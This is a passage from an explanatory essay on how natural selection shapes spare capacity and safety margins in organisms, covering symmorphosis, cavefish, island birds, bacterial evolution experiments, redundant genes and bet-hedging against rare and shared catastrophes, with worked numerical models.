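In 1981 the physiologists Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed a stricter hypothesis, symmorphosis, which holds that an animal builds and maintains no more structure than it needs to function. They were thinking of the chain that carries oxygen from the lungs through the heart and blood vessels to the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy. If a heart can deliver only four litres of oxygen a minute, lungs that can absorb six have capacity that goes unused, and selection should shrink them until every link has the same capacity.

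Observed reserves don't fit well with symmorphosis, the idea that every link in a physiological chain has matching capacity. Even *Effects of high-intensity interval training with hyperbaric oxygen*, which based its design on symmorphosis, makes an exception for the lungs, whose capacity exceeds demand. *Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* found that older people's mitochondria could use more oxygen than their circulation delivered, while other researchers found that the mitochondria set the limit in endurance athletes. So different links can have spare capacity in different people.

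The lungs may have spare capacity because they barely respond to training, which strengthens the heart and adds mitochondria to the muscles. Hoppeler and Weibel, in *Limits for Oxygen and Substrate Transport in Mammals*, suggest that the lungs may therefore become the limiting step once training has improved everything else. On this view, an untrained person's spare lung capacity would let that person become fit later.

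Weibel (2000), in *Symmorphosis*, allowed for such cases by matching capacity to the highest expected demand, possibly with a safety margin. This version of the hypothesis is more realistic but harder to test, because a biologist who finds spare capacity can count it as part of the expected demand. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. A 2016 report, *Oxygen diffusion capacity scales as oxygen …*, describes calculations in which the capacity for oxygen to diffuse into the body rose with body size at the same rate as resting oxygen use. The two rates would match just as well if every species had exactly twice the capacity it needed at rest.

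Critics of symmorphosis have argued that parts of the body only have to match adequately. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* adds that selection depends on the average success of genes, so the deaths of some individuals in exceptional conditions may not affect the outcome. Selection therefore need not provide for every emergency or remove every surplus. How much spare capacity it favors depends on how a little more would affect survival and reproduction.

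### A worked example

Take an animal whose normal load is 1, and let x be its capacity beyond that, so that its safety factor relative to the normal load is 1 + x. Suppose that

survival = 1 − exp(−3x) and fecundity = exp(−0.02x),

where survival is the probability of living to breed and fecundity is the number of offspring a survivor has, relative to an animal that spends nothing on spare capacity. The numbers are invented, but the shapes are reasonable. The first bit of margin saves many lives and later bits save fewer, while each addition takes about 2% per unit off the number of offspring. Fitness is the product of the two.

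| x | Safety factor (normal load) | Survival | Fecundity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.777 | 0.990 | 0.769 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.931 |
| 1.67 | 2.67 | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.942 |

The peak is where a little more capacity raises survival by the same proportion as it lowers fecundity:

3 / (exp(3x) − 1) = 0.02.

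This gives exp(3x) = 151 and x = ln(151)/3, or about 1.67, so the best safety factor is about 2.67. This is the same first-order rule, with benefit and cost expressed as proportions of fitness.

If spare capacity reduces fecundity ten times as steeply, 0.2 replaces 0.02, exp(3x) falls to 16, and x falls to about 0.92. The safety factor drops only to about 1.92, because the best x depends on the logarithm of that coefficient. An animal can therefore keep a considerable reserve even when maintaining it substantially reduces fecundity. But if the objective is fecundity alone, and the animal and the original coefficient of 0.02 stay the same, x falls to zero, because exp(−0.02x) is highest when the animal has no spare capacity.

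The example favors margins by assuming that an animal without any is certain to die. If lacking a margin instead kills only a fraction d of animals, survival is 1 − d·exp(−3x). When the margin reduces offspring as much as in the original example, the best x is zero whenever d is below 1 in 151, or about 0.7%. When it reduces offspring ten times as much, the threshold rises to 1 in 16. This reproduces Alexander's result that selection should eliminate a structure whose failure matters too little. Including survival in the objective therefore protects only margins that save enough lives to make up for the lost offspring.

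The fitness peak is also lopsided. An animal with one unit less capacity than the best amount loses about 11% of its fitness, while an animal with one unit more loses about 1.4%. If growth is imprecise, so that animals with the same genes end up with different capacities, genes that produce an average capacity above the peak can do better on average than genes that produce an average exactly at it. Vercken, Wellenreuther and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff*, developed a general model of this effect and applied it to the human lung. The lung's airways fork repeatedly, and each branch is some fraction of its parent's size. Breathing takes more energy if the branches shrink too fast, and the airways take up room needed for absorbing oxygen if they shrink too slowly. In the model, the most efficient fraction is about 0.79, but fitness falls more steeply below that value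 than above it. Real lungs average about 0.85, which is on the safe side, and in the model they have less than a third of the airflow resistance of the most efficient shape.

Hamant denies that evolution optimizes and describes it as a series of stress tests. In the example, the survival term represents the stress test, and the product of survival and fecundity is still highest when the organism keeps a reserve.

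### When some organs fail more often than others

In a story biologists like to tell, which is probably untrue, Henry Ford sent agents to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never wore out. He learned that the kingpins had years of life left and ordered cheaper ones. By this logic, selection should weaken any organ that outlasts the others, until all of them fail at the same rate.

Robert Laird and Thomas Sherratt's *The Economics of Evolution* (2010) showed that the logic is wrong when some parts need more resources than others. Selection equalizes marginal returns, the extra fitness gained from the last unit of resources put into each organ, and this generally leaves the failure rates unequal. In the worked example, an animal needs two organs to survive. Both have the same survival curve, but each unit of spare capacity uses 0.02 units of resources in the first organ and 0.2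 in the second. The best margins are 1.67 for the first organ, which fails in about 0.7% of animals, and 0.92 for the second, which fails in about 6%. An animal that moved resources from the first organ to the second until both failed equally often would have lower fitness.

This also weakens the case for symmorphosis, because links in a chain should have equal capacities only under special conditions. A strong organ beside a fragile one may have taken fewer resources to reinforce, so the difference isn't evidence that selection failed to remove excess capacity.

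Selection favors keeping the margin in the worked example, because an animal that lost it would have lower fitness, even if it put everything it saved into reproduction. Selection can therefore favor the kind of spare capacity that Taleb compares to an insurance premium. A kidney or bone that resembles the example is not a counterexample to the margin-consumption thesis.

### Whether the argument is circular

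A critic can fairly object that, with this answer, no organ could count against the thesis. For any organ with spare capacity, a defender can say that the capacity must help the animal survive, or selection would have removed it. The only evidence for the benefit is then that the spare capacity still exists. With two adjustable numbers for costs and benefits, the defender could also draw a curve that peaks at the organ's actual size.

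The theory of safety factors still has this problem to some extent. Alexander admits that biologists can't yet apply his model quantitatively, because they measure the harm from a bone's failure in deaths and the burden of growing and moving it in energy, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. As evidence that spare capacity has disadvantages, Diamond pointed out that many capacities differ little between wild animals of the same population, typically with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean or less. He inferred that selection acts against both too little capacity and too much. But tight control of growth could also keep the differences small, and Diamond still had to ask what eliminates the animals with far more capacity than average. He suggested that some reserves might be by-products, where an animal needs a lot of some component for one job and so has a surplus for another.

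Vercken and colleagues come closer to a test, because they calculated the shape of the fitness curve from the physics of airflow. But they chose the amount of variation that best fitted the lungs they were trying to explain, so the agreement is weaker evidence. Measuring that variation independently would allow a real prediction.

A better approach is to predict how a margin should differ between populations before measuring it. Lowell (1985), in *Selection for increased safety factors of biological structures as environmental unpredictability increases*, did this with limpets, shore animals whose conical shells have to withstand prying forces. The safety factor was average shell strength divided by the maximal possible load. Theory predicts a larger factor where conditions are less predictable, and Lowell found that it rose with the variability of shell strength. The prediction could have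 failed, so the result supports the theory in a way that the mere existence of strong shells can't. However, the study covers only one kind of structure and doesn't show what a limpet would gain from a thinner shell.

A test that removes the benefit of a defence but leaves its burden would answer the objection. If a population moves to a place where a danger no longer exists, its members still use resources to maintain their defences against it but get nothing back. The margin-consumption thesis predicts that those defences will shrink over the generations, provided that heritable variation lets selection reduce them and that the resources saved are large enough for selection to act on. If a margin that used substantial resources persisted under those conditions, defenders of the thesis could no longer call it protected, and it would be a real counterexample. Animals on islands without predators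 and in caves without light have been through versions of this test.

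## What happens to spare capacity that stops paying

When a danger disappears or an organ falls out of use, a population can lose the unneeded structure in two ways. Selection favours animals that build less of it, because they have more energy left for growth and breeding. Mutations that damage the structure can also accumulate, because selection stops removing them once they do their carriers no harm. Only the first process supports the margin-consumption thesis, since the second would happen even if the structure used no resources.

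Selection against unused structures and their decay through mutation should leave different traces. Selection can work within a few thousand generations, and it should most strongly affect the structures that use the most energy, in one population after another. Decay usually takes longer, speeds up with the mutation rate, and disables whichever genes happen to mutate.

### Eyes in dark caves

The Mexican tetra is a small river fish with ordinary eyes, but the species also lives in at least 30 caves, where it is typically blind. In a dark cave, an eye is capacity that the fish can't use but that still takes energy to maintain. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision, including the brain's processing of signals from the eyes, uses 15% of a one-gram fish's resting metabolism and 5% of an 8.5-gram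 fish's.

How much that energy matters depends on the food supply. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) report in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* that Charles Breder, an early observer of the caves, doubted that the fish were short of food, although darkness makes any food harder to find. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, whose cells then die, so any saving probably comes from not maintaining eyes later in life.

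The geneticist Horst Wilkens has argued for about 50 years that selection played no part. On his account, mutations that damaged the eye built up because they did no harm in the dark, and genetic drift, the chance change in gene frequencies, spread them. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the probability that broken copies of such a gene have completely replaced working ones by generation t:

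P = 1 − (4Nv + 1)e^(−vt).

Here v is the rate at which mutation breaks the gene, and N is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which chance would have as much influence as it does in the real one. By one estimate, 161,000 to 191,000 generations separate the cave and surface fish. If t is in that range, N is 200, and v is 1 in 100,000, P is about 80% to 85%, so decay had enough time. As Culver and colleagues stress, calculations like this show only that a process could have produced the change.

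The formula also ignores fish that wander in from the surface and bring working genes with them. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled this immigration. Without selection, the share of gene copies that cause blindness settles at roughly

(mQ + v) / (m + v),

where m is the fraction of the cave population that arrives from the surface each generation and Q is the share of blindness copies among surface fish. If m is 1 in 10,000, Q is 1% and v is again 1 in 100,000, the share stops at about 10%, and most fish keep their sight. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness would have to raise fitness by at least 0.5%, and perhaps by as much as 50%, to win out in this species. A fully isolated cave would need no selection at all, so the estimate depends on how many surface fish get in.

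Genome data now favour selection as the explanation for trait loss in cavefish. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) searched the genomes of 248 fish for selective sweeps, places where one version of a stretch of DNA seems to have spread quickly because it raised fitness. On average, they found signs of selection in about 21% of the genome in cave populations and 14% in surface populations. The sweeps in cave populations included more eye-development genes than expected by chance. The versions that spread arose 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, about when the fish entered the caves.

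We can't tell from a sweep in an eye gene which of the gene's effects selection favoured. Extra activity of the gene *sonic hedgehog* makes the eye degenerate but also produces more taste buds, which may help a fish feed in the dark. Selection for better feeding could then have removed the eye as a side effect, even if the energy saved was trivial. In that case the fish still lost an unprotected capacity in exchange for something that raised fitness, as the thesis predicts, but saving energy wasn't the reason.

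Another family of cavefish, the amblyopsids of eastern North America, shows what happens later. In *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* (2025), Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues examined 88 genes related to light. Mutations had disabled between 10% and 48% of them in blind species, but no more than 3% in surface relatives. Different lineages had lost different genes, as expected if the genes decayed by mutation, and the paper concludes that most of this damage came after the eyes had already degenerated. The Mexican tetra, which entered its caves much more recently, lost its eyes while nearly all its genes for vision were still intact. Its reference genome has only one disabled gene of this kind.

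Culver and colleagues think both processes contributed and that the long argument over which one was responsible was partly a false choice. The evolutionary physiologist Nicolas Rohner told Knowable Magazine, for *How the cavefish lost its eyes*, that most researchers now agree that losing unneeded eyes must have some advantage.

### Flight muscles on islands

A bird's flight muscles are closer to a safety margin in the ordinary sense. Escaping a predator takes a burst of power that a bird rarely needs otherwise, and on an island with few predators it needs such bursts even less often.

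Wright, Steadman and Witt (2016), in *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds*, weighed the flight muscles of more than 8,000 birds from 868 species. The 38 species that live only on islands had smaller flight muscles for their body mass than their continental relatives. Wright and colleagues then measured skeletons from 366 populations on 80 islands, using the keel of the breastbone as a guide to muscle size. Birds had smaller keels and longer legs on islands with fewer kinds of birds of prey and no native mammalian predators. These two factors explained about half of the variation in the balance between wings and legs, while island area explained 28%.

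Decay by mutation doesn't fit this pattern well. Random mutations could shrink a muscle, but there is little reason for them to also lengthen the legs across nine bird families with different ways of life. The evidence for selection is still indirect, because Wright and colleagues didn't measure how much energy smaller muscles save or how that saving affects breeding. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* adds that some flightless birds have a lower resting metabolism than related species that fly, which suggests a saving.

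Wings may also first become small relative to the body because the body grows, rather than because smaller wings save resources. Heers, Coultley and Gregorio (2026) found that this happened in Indian Runner ducks, in *A transition toward flightlessness in Mallards, Indian Runner Ducks*. Body growth can't fully explain the small wings of the island birds, whose body size changed in no consistent direction.

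Most island birds can still fly, and many of those in the study need flight to feed. Flight had become less valuable to them, and they lost part of their capacity for it, as the first-order rule predicts. Some birds lost flight altogether where it no longer helped with feeding either. According to *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail*, a rail on the Indian Ocean atoll of Aldabra became flightless in less than 130,000 years.

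### Bacteria that eat only glucose

Nobody watched the cavefish or the rails change, but in the microbiologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, researchers can compare descendants directly with their ancestors. Since 1988, 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* have lived on glucose as their only intended food. Each day, researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. The ancestor could also grow on many other foods, an ability that became spare capacity when the experiment began.

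All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. The loss was fast because mutation deleted the ribose genes unusually often, in about 5 of every 100,000 cells per generation, and because the mutants were 1% to 2% fitter on glucose. Mutation alone would have removed the ability from only about 10% of cells in 2,000 generations. With a 1.5% advantage, mutants can go from one cell in 10,000 to 99% of the population in under 1,000 generations. When researchers put the ribose genes back into two of the mutants, the advantage disappeared, so the deletion itself had caused it.

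Ribose was a poor guide to the other foods. An earlier study by Cooper and Lenski measured respiration on many of them after 20,000 generations and found rapid losses in population after population, which suggested selection. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the test and noticed that respiration had fallen even on glucose, where the bacteria were clearly doing better than their ancestor, so they measured growth instead. At 20,000 generations, they found that growth on a food had improved in 165 cases and worsened in 99. By 50,000 generations, there were 119 improvements and 167 declines.

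Most of the late damage occurred in populations whose DNA repair had broken down, which raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Five of the seven strains with this defect grew more poorly on nearly every alternative food. In the strains with normal mutation rates, improvements still outnumbered declines by 80 to 52. If selection had removed these abilities mainly because they were a burden, a high mutation rate should have mattered much less. Leiby and Marx also cooled the cultures from 37°C to 30°C, because mutations often make proteins unstable at warmer temperatures. Cooling restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where high-mutation strains had lost it, compared with 6 of 23 cases in the other strains.

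The bacteria kept many seemingly unneeded abilities, partly because some were still useful. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows and can eat it once the glucose runs out, and growth on acetate improved in almost every population. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the experiment, adds that cells living on glucose must make all their other components from it, and that some of the reactions for using other foods share steps with this process. Other abilities may have used very few resources, since *E. coli* switches off many food-processing genes when the food is absent.

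The experiment is too short to show whether selection would eventually remove capacities that reduce fitness as little as these do. If losing one raised fitness by one part in a million, the ratio of cells without it to cells with it would rise by only about 5% over 50,000 generations.

### Small genomes in the ocean

Ocean bacteria have had far longer to evolve. One common group, SAR11, supplied 27% of the copies of a standard marker gene in samples from the Sargasso Sea, according to *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data*. A typical member has about 1.3 million base pairs of DNA, compared with roughly 4.6 million in a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

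The usual explanation, set out in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, is genome streamlining. Copying DNA takes nutrients that are scarce in the open ocean, so a cell that loses a superfluous gene gains a slight advantage. In an enormous population, chance has little influence, so selection can act on even a tiny advantage.

A small genome alone does not establish streamlining, because bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells also have small genomes. According to *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, streamlining should shorten the gaps between genes and accompany strong selection on proteins. In many bacteria inside host cells, however, broken genes linger and selection on proteins is weak, which suggests that their small, isolated populations lost genes through mutation and chance.

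Biologists disagree about why *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant photosynthetic ocean bacterium, has a small genome. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* attributes it to selection that removed many genes of small effect. *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus* places the loss in a period when the effective population size was unusually low, so chance could have eliminated genes that were still slightly useful. Today's vast population is therefore weak evidence about the cause. The case that selection favored a smaller genome is stronger for SAR11, another group of ocean bacteria, whose cells exchange DNA much more often. This exchange lets selection act on individual genes instead of whole genomes.

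According to the Black Queen hypothesis, a bacterium can also drop a gene that uses a lot of resources when its neighbours do the same job and their products leak into the water. The function is still vital, but the cell's own copy of the gene no longer protects it as long as the neighbours remain.

### Genes that seem idle

Selection and decay both remove capacity that is no longer useful, so it is puzzling that living cells carry many genes that appear useless. Biologists have built a collection of baker's yeast strains, each lacking one of the yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. About 80% of these deletions have no obvious effect in rich laboratory medium. On that evidence, most of the genome looks like spare capacity that selection does not protect.

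Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, tested the collection in 1,144 experiments involving drugs and other chemicals, missing nutrients and other kinds of stress. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one of them. A gene that seems unnecessary in a warm flask full of sugar may be needed when an amino acid runs out or a toxin arrives, so testing yeast only in rich medium overstates how many genes it can do without.

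The exact figure of 97% depends on the statistical threshold, because with so many experiments some effects will appear by chance. Many of the chemicals were also drugs that wild yeast never encounters, and a gene that helps against a modern drug may not have helped any ancestor. Selection maintains a gene for its average effect over the conditions that yeast has actually faced.

Finding no effect at all would be even harder to interpret. Growth tests of this kind can easily miss a difference of a fraction of a percent, but in a yeast population with an effective size of, say, ten million, selection can act on differences thousands of times smaller. Selection can therefore preserve a gene whose benefit no laboratory has detected. The screens don't prove that every yeast gene provides a net benefit, but they undermine the inference that a gene is useless if removing it has no observed effect.

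### When two genes do the same job

Many organisms have pairs of duplicate genes that seem to back each other up. It is especially puzzling that both genes persist, because if genes A and B do exactly the same job, a mutation that breaks B does no harm while A works. Selection would not remove the mutation, so B should eventually decay.

Nowak, Boerlijst and colleagues (1997), in *Evolution of genetic redundancy*, used a mathematical model to find out when such pairs can last. Two identical genes with the same mutation rate are not stable, although in a large population chance may take a very long time to eliminate one of them. They found three situations in which selection keeps both:

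- A does the job slightly better than B, but mutations break A more often. B survives because it is the more durable copy.
- B also has a job of its own, which selection maintains. B then keeps its ability to stand in for A, provided that mutations seldom destroy this ability alone.
- Either gene sometimes fails during an individual's development even though its DNA is intact. B survives as a backup if these developmental errors are more common than the mutations that break it.

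The case of developmental errors is the closest to an ordinary safety margin, and a simplified version shows why the error rate matters. Suppose A fails in a fraction d of individuals, who die unless B works. Having B then raises survival by about d. Mutations break B at a rate v per generation, and maintaining B lowers fitness by c. B persists if

d > c + v.

With d at 1 in 10,000, c at 1 in 100,000 and v at 1 in a million, the backup, B, easily survives. An experimenter who deleted B would have to examine tens of thousands of individuals to notice anything wrong. If A became perfectly reliable, d would fall to zero and B would decay.

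A duplicate gene that seems idle may therefore be a safety margin that selection protects. Biologists can test this without assuming the answer by measuring mutation rates and developmental error rates separately, then checking whether long-lasting duplicates occur under the conditions the model requires.

### Costs too small for selection to remove

Some surplus does survive without being useful. A new mutation begins in a single individual, which may die before breeding for reasons that have nothing to do with the mutation. If the mutation raises fitness only slightly, luck decides its fate. Suppose it deletes a useless stretch of DNA and raises fitness by a fraction s. A formula from the population geneticist Motoo Kimura gives its chance of taking over the population, relative to a mutation that has no effect:

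R = x / (1 − e^(−x)).

In an organism with one copy of each gene, x = 2Ns, and in one with two copies, x = 4Ns if each copy of the deletion adds s. When s is much smaller than 1/N, x is close to zero and R is close to 1. The deletion then does about as well as a mutation with no effect, and selection can't remove the surplus.

The same saving can therefore matter a great deal in one species and not at all in another. A saving of one part in a million can matter in a bacterium such as *E. coli*, for which an effective population size of 100 million is plausible, but not in humans, whose effective size is roughly 20,000. The human estimate is based on two copies of the genome differing at about one site in 1,000 and a mutation rate of about 1.2 in 100 million per site.

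| | Bacterium | Mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size, N | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/N | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| x, for a saving of 1 in a million | 200 | 0.08 |
| Chance of taking over, relative to a mutation with no effect | 200 times | 1.04 times |

Selection will eventually remove the surplus in the bacterium, but a deletion with so small an advantage would take tens of millions of generations to spread. In the mammal, the deletion is only 4% more likely to spread than one that saves nothing. Selection acts just as weakly on small benefits, including protection against rare events.

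The gap between real bacteria and mammals is probably even wider, because an extra gene uses a smaller share of a large cell's energy. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, compared the energy needed to maintain and use a gene with the energy the whole cell needs. They found that the gene's share is usually large enough for selection to act on in bacteria, but not in complex organisms with small effective populations. This helps explain why SAR11 has so little surplus DNA, while protein-coding sequences make up less than 2% of the human genome.

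Surplus DNA in mammals uses resources and may do nothing for fitness, but it doesn't refute the margin-consumption thesis, because selection in mammals is too weak to remove it. This argument would be circular if the only evidence of weak selection were that the surplus persists, but the evidence is the estimate of N, which comes from harmless variation across the genome.

However, weak selection can't explain why large spare organs persist. If an organ lowers a mammal's fitness by even one part in 1,000, that reduction is 20 times the threshold of 1/N. Weak selection also can't explain why unused abilities would keep working. If a gene's function no longer matters, mutations will break it, however little the gene lowers fitness, and only useless DNA will remain. If a spare organ still works after millions of years, selection must be maintaining its genes, either because the spare capacity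 is useful or because the same genes have another useful function.

### Robust systems with weaker parts

Backup systems also make it less important for the parts they protect to be reliable. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (2007), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank modelled an organism with two traits, one that performs a task and one that corrects or absorbs its errors. Better correction makes each error less harmful, which weakens selection on the first trait. That trait then often evolves towards a form that uses fewer resources but is less reliable.

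The earlier worked example, which balanced survival against fecundity, shows how far this can go. Let x now be the resources an organism puts into a component, which fails with probability exp(−3x), and let b be the fraction of failures that go uncorrected and are fatal. Survival is then 1 − b·exp(−3x), and fecundity is the same as before. Without correction, b is 1, the best x is again about 1.67, and the component fails in 0.66% of individuals. Now suppose a repair mechanism evolves that corrects 90% of failures, so that b falls to 0.1. At first, deaths fall by 90%. But the best x is now about 0.90, and as selection moves the component there, its failure rate rises to 6.6%. One failure in ten is still fatal, so 0.66% of individuals die, exactly as before, and the whole benefit of the repair mechanism is that the organism puts fewer resources into the component.

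The cancellation is exact because the curve is exponential, and with other curves the organism might keep some of the extra safety. Frank's result is also theoretical, and weak components in a real organism could have other causes. But the mechanism is the one the margin-consumption thesis describes. The component's reliability was a protected margin while its failures were fatal, and the repair mechanism removed most of that protection.

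Frank compares this to computer storage, where an array of disks that keeps redundant copies of data can survive the failure of a single disk, so its owner can buy cheaper, less reliable ones. In organisms, he suggests, new layers of correction may build up over evolutionary time while the parts beneath them get worse, leaving the organism dependent on the correction. In the example, losing the repair mechanism after the component has decayed would kill 6.6% of individuals, ten times as many as died before the mechanism evolved.

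## How selection responds to rare lethal events

Natural selection can favor a backup gene or a spare organ because it prevents deaths that happen in every generation. Many dangers are much rarer. A wildfire may reach a given stretch of forest only once in a thousand years, yet some plants have seeds that germinate after fire or stumps that sprout again. In *Risk management in biological evolution*, Wagner (2003) asked how such protection can evolve when most of its carriers die without needing it.

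How selection responds to rare lethal events depends on how many individuals a danger strikes at once. Independent risks, such as snakebites and falls, strike individuals separately, so others of the same type survive. A shared risk, such as a severe drought, strikes all or most individuals of a type at the same time. Selection acts on large populations over many generations, and deaths directly make vulnerable types less common. These advantages help against independent risks but are much less reliable against shared ones.

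### Dangers that strike individuals separately

Wagner compares two types of organism that reproduce without sex. The unprotected type has a birth rate of b₀ and dies from the rare danger at a rate of d₀. The protected type has a lower birth rate, bᵣ, and a lower death rate from the danger, dᵣ. Both die from all other causes at the same rate, d. Their growth rates are

r₀ = b₀ − (d + d₀) and rᵣ = bᵣ − (d + dᵣ).

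The protected type's share of the population increases whenever rᵣ is greater than r₀. The other causes of death cancel out, which leaves

b₀ − bᵣ < d₀ − dᵣ.

Protection spreads when it costs fewer births than the deaths it prevents.

Wagner's example has 100,000 organisms with protection against a rare lethal danger and 100,000 without it. Each year, the danger kills an unprotected organism with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a protected one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the unprotected type loses 100 members a year and the protected type loses 10. Protection will spread as long as it reduces its carriers' births by fewer than 90 a year. If it does not reduce births at all, its share will rise from half of the population to 99% in about 5,100 years. A single unprotected family line would go about 1,000 years, on average, before its first death from this cause.

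This is ordinary expected-value maximization with deaths included. A death removes one organism and a lost birth fails to add one, so 90 deaths count the same as 90 missing births. Although almost no family has encountered the danger, selection can act on it because 100,000 organisms face the risk every year and about 100 of them die. A learning system that maximized an average score would favour the same protection if it had as many trials and its score counted deaths as heavily.

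Selection reliably favors protection only when the population is large enough. With 1,000 organisms of each type and the same risks, the expected difference is only 0.9 deaths a year, and chance has much more influence on which type spreads. Wagner concludes that selection can't maintain protection against a danger so rare that no member of the population meets it for a long time.

In a large population, selection can still respond to remarkably rare dangers. Some viruses lie dormant in the DNA of bacteria, and when stress threatens to kill the host cell, they make copies of themselves and escape. If mutation destroys this ability at a rate ν per generation and the ability has a net advantage of Δr, the share of viruses that keep it settles at no less than

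1 − ν/Δr.

Wagner estimates ν at one in a million, so an advantage of one in 100,000 is enough to keep the ability in 90% of the viruses. For bacteria that divide 100 to 300 times a year, one life-threatening stress every 300 to 1,000 years provides that advantage. But this holds only if the ability barely slows growth. If it slowed growth by one part in 10,000, the disadvantage would be ten times the advantage.

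Natural selection preserves a protective trait that substantially reduces fitness only if the danger it protects against is common. Wagner calculates that an ability reducing a bacterium's growth by 1% will last if about 1.1% of cells in each generation face a shortage that would kill them without it. By the same rule, a spare organ that reduced an animal's fitness by 1% would have to save more than one animal in 100 from dying before it bred.

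When individuals face independent risks, selection also does little to favor steady results for their own sake. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, imagine a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or put them in separate nests, each with a 50% chance of flooding. Either way, she can expect one surviving offspring. Separate nests make her less likely to lose both eggs, but if nests flood independently, even a small disadvantage to using a second nest can outweigh this benefit, because the risk is already spread across other members of her type.

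### Dangers that strike everyone at once

Shared risks are different because growth compounds across generations. Suppose type B is better protected than type A but reproduces more slowly in normal generations, and a catastrophe affects every individual in one generation out of 100.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in a normal generation | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication in a catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.50 |
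| Arithmetic mean | 1.010 | 0.995 |
| Geometric mean | 0.974 | 0.993 |

Type A has the higher arithmetic mean fitness. But over 99 normal generations and one catastrophe, A multiplies by 1.02⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.07, while B multiplies by 0.5. The ratio of B to A therefore grows about sevenfold every 100 generations. Biologists measure this with geometric mean fitness, the average rate at which a type multiplies over successive generations, which a single near-zero generation can sharply lower. Both geometric means are below 1 here, so both types would eventually die out unless survivors breed faster when the population is less crowded. If crowding affects both types equally, B still outcompetes A.

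The result reverses if the same danger strikes individuals separately, which changes only the timing of the deaths and not each individual's odds. In every generation, 1% of each type meets the catastrophe, so A's population multiplies by 1.010 and B's by 0.995. The ratio of A to B grows more than fourfold every 100 generations.

B's advantage also depends on how often shared catastrophes occur. B does 50 times as well as A in a catastrophe, and A does 2% better in each normal generation, so A needs

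ln(50) / ln(1.02) ≈ 198

normal generations to make up for one catastrophe. If catastrophes are rarer than about one in 199 generations, A wins in the long run.

Because of the logarithm, a catastrophe's frequency matters more than its severity. If only one in 10,000 of type A survived a catastrophe, instead of one in 100, the limit would rise only from 199 generations to about 431.

According to *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, a decision that risks the extinction of the whole population is never optimal under a purely shared risk, however large the possible gain. This holds over the very long run, but if a catastrophe would kill every member of type A, selection may still eliminate the safer type B before the catastrophe comes. If A and B start in equal numbers in a population of one million, A's 2% advantage reduces B to about one individual after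 700 normal generations, and a catastrophe that kills A then comes too late to help B.

Most real dangers are partly shared. Starrfelt and Kokko separate the variance in each individual's success, σ², from the correlation between individuals of the same type, ρ. In a large population with moderate variation, geometric mean fitness is roughly

μ − ρσ²/(2μ),

where μ is the arithmetic mean. When risks are independent, ρ is zero and only the average matters.

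Their example is a plant specialized for wet years, which has a success of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in equally common dry years. Its arithmetic mean is 0.8, higher than that of a generalist that scores 0.785 every year. But if all plants share the same weather, the generalist replaces the specialist, whose geometric mean is only 0.775. With these numbers, the generalist wins if the correlation between plants' weather is above about 0.6. Below that, enough specialists have good weather each year to make up for the others. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) reports simulations in which strategies with riskier payoffs likewise evolved where individuals' fortunes were less correlated.

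### Bet-hedging in plants and bacteria

The generalist plant is a case of bet-hedging, in which a type has lower average success but its success varies less. A type can also hedge by producing different kinds of offspring. In the rainfall example, if 44% of a type's seeds become dry-year specialists and the rest become wet-year specialists, its geometric mean is 0.795, which is higher than the generalist's.

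Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert spread their germination over several years, and *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals to precipitation* calls delayed germination the classic example of bet-hedging. A dormant seed produces no offspring that year, but it survives a drought that kills every growing plant. Dormant seeds are a safety margin against this shared risk, and droughts come often enough for selection to maintain that margin.

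A reserve of dormant seeds may also change which traits selection favours in growing plants. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation* points out that plant species with more variable success after germination also keep more of their seeds dormant. The usual interpretation is that variable conditions favoured dormancy. But a large seed bank could also have allowed riskier growth to spread, much as a repair mechanism can allow the parts it protects to become less reliable.

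*Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues, 2009) reports a hedge evolving in the laboratory. The researchers grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken containers. When a new kind of colony appeared, they ended the round and started the next with cells from one colony of that kind, excluding the old kind completely. Each exclusion acted as a catastrophe that eliminated every cell of the common type.

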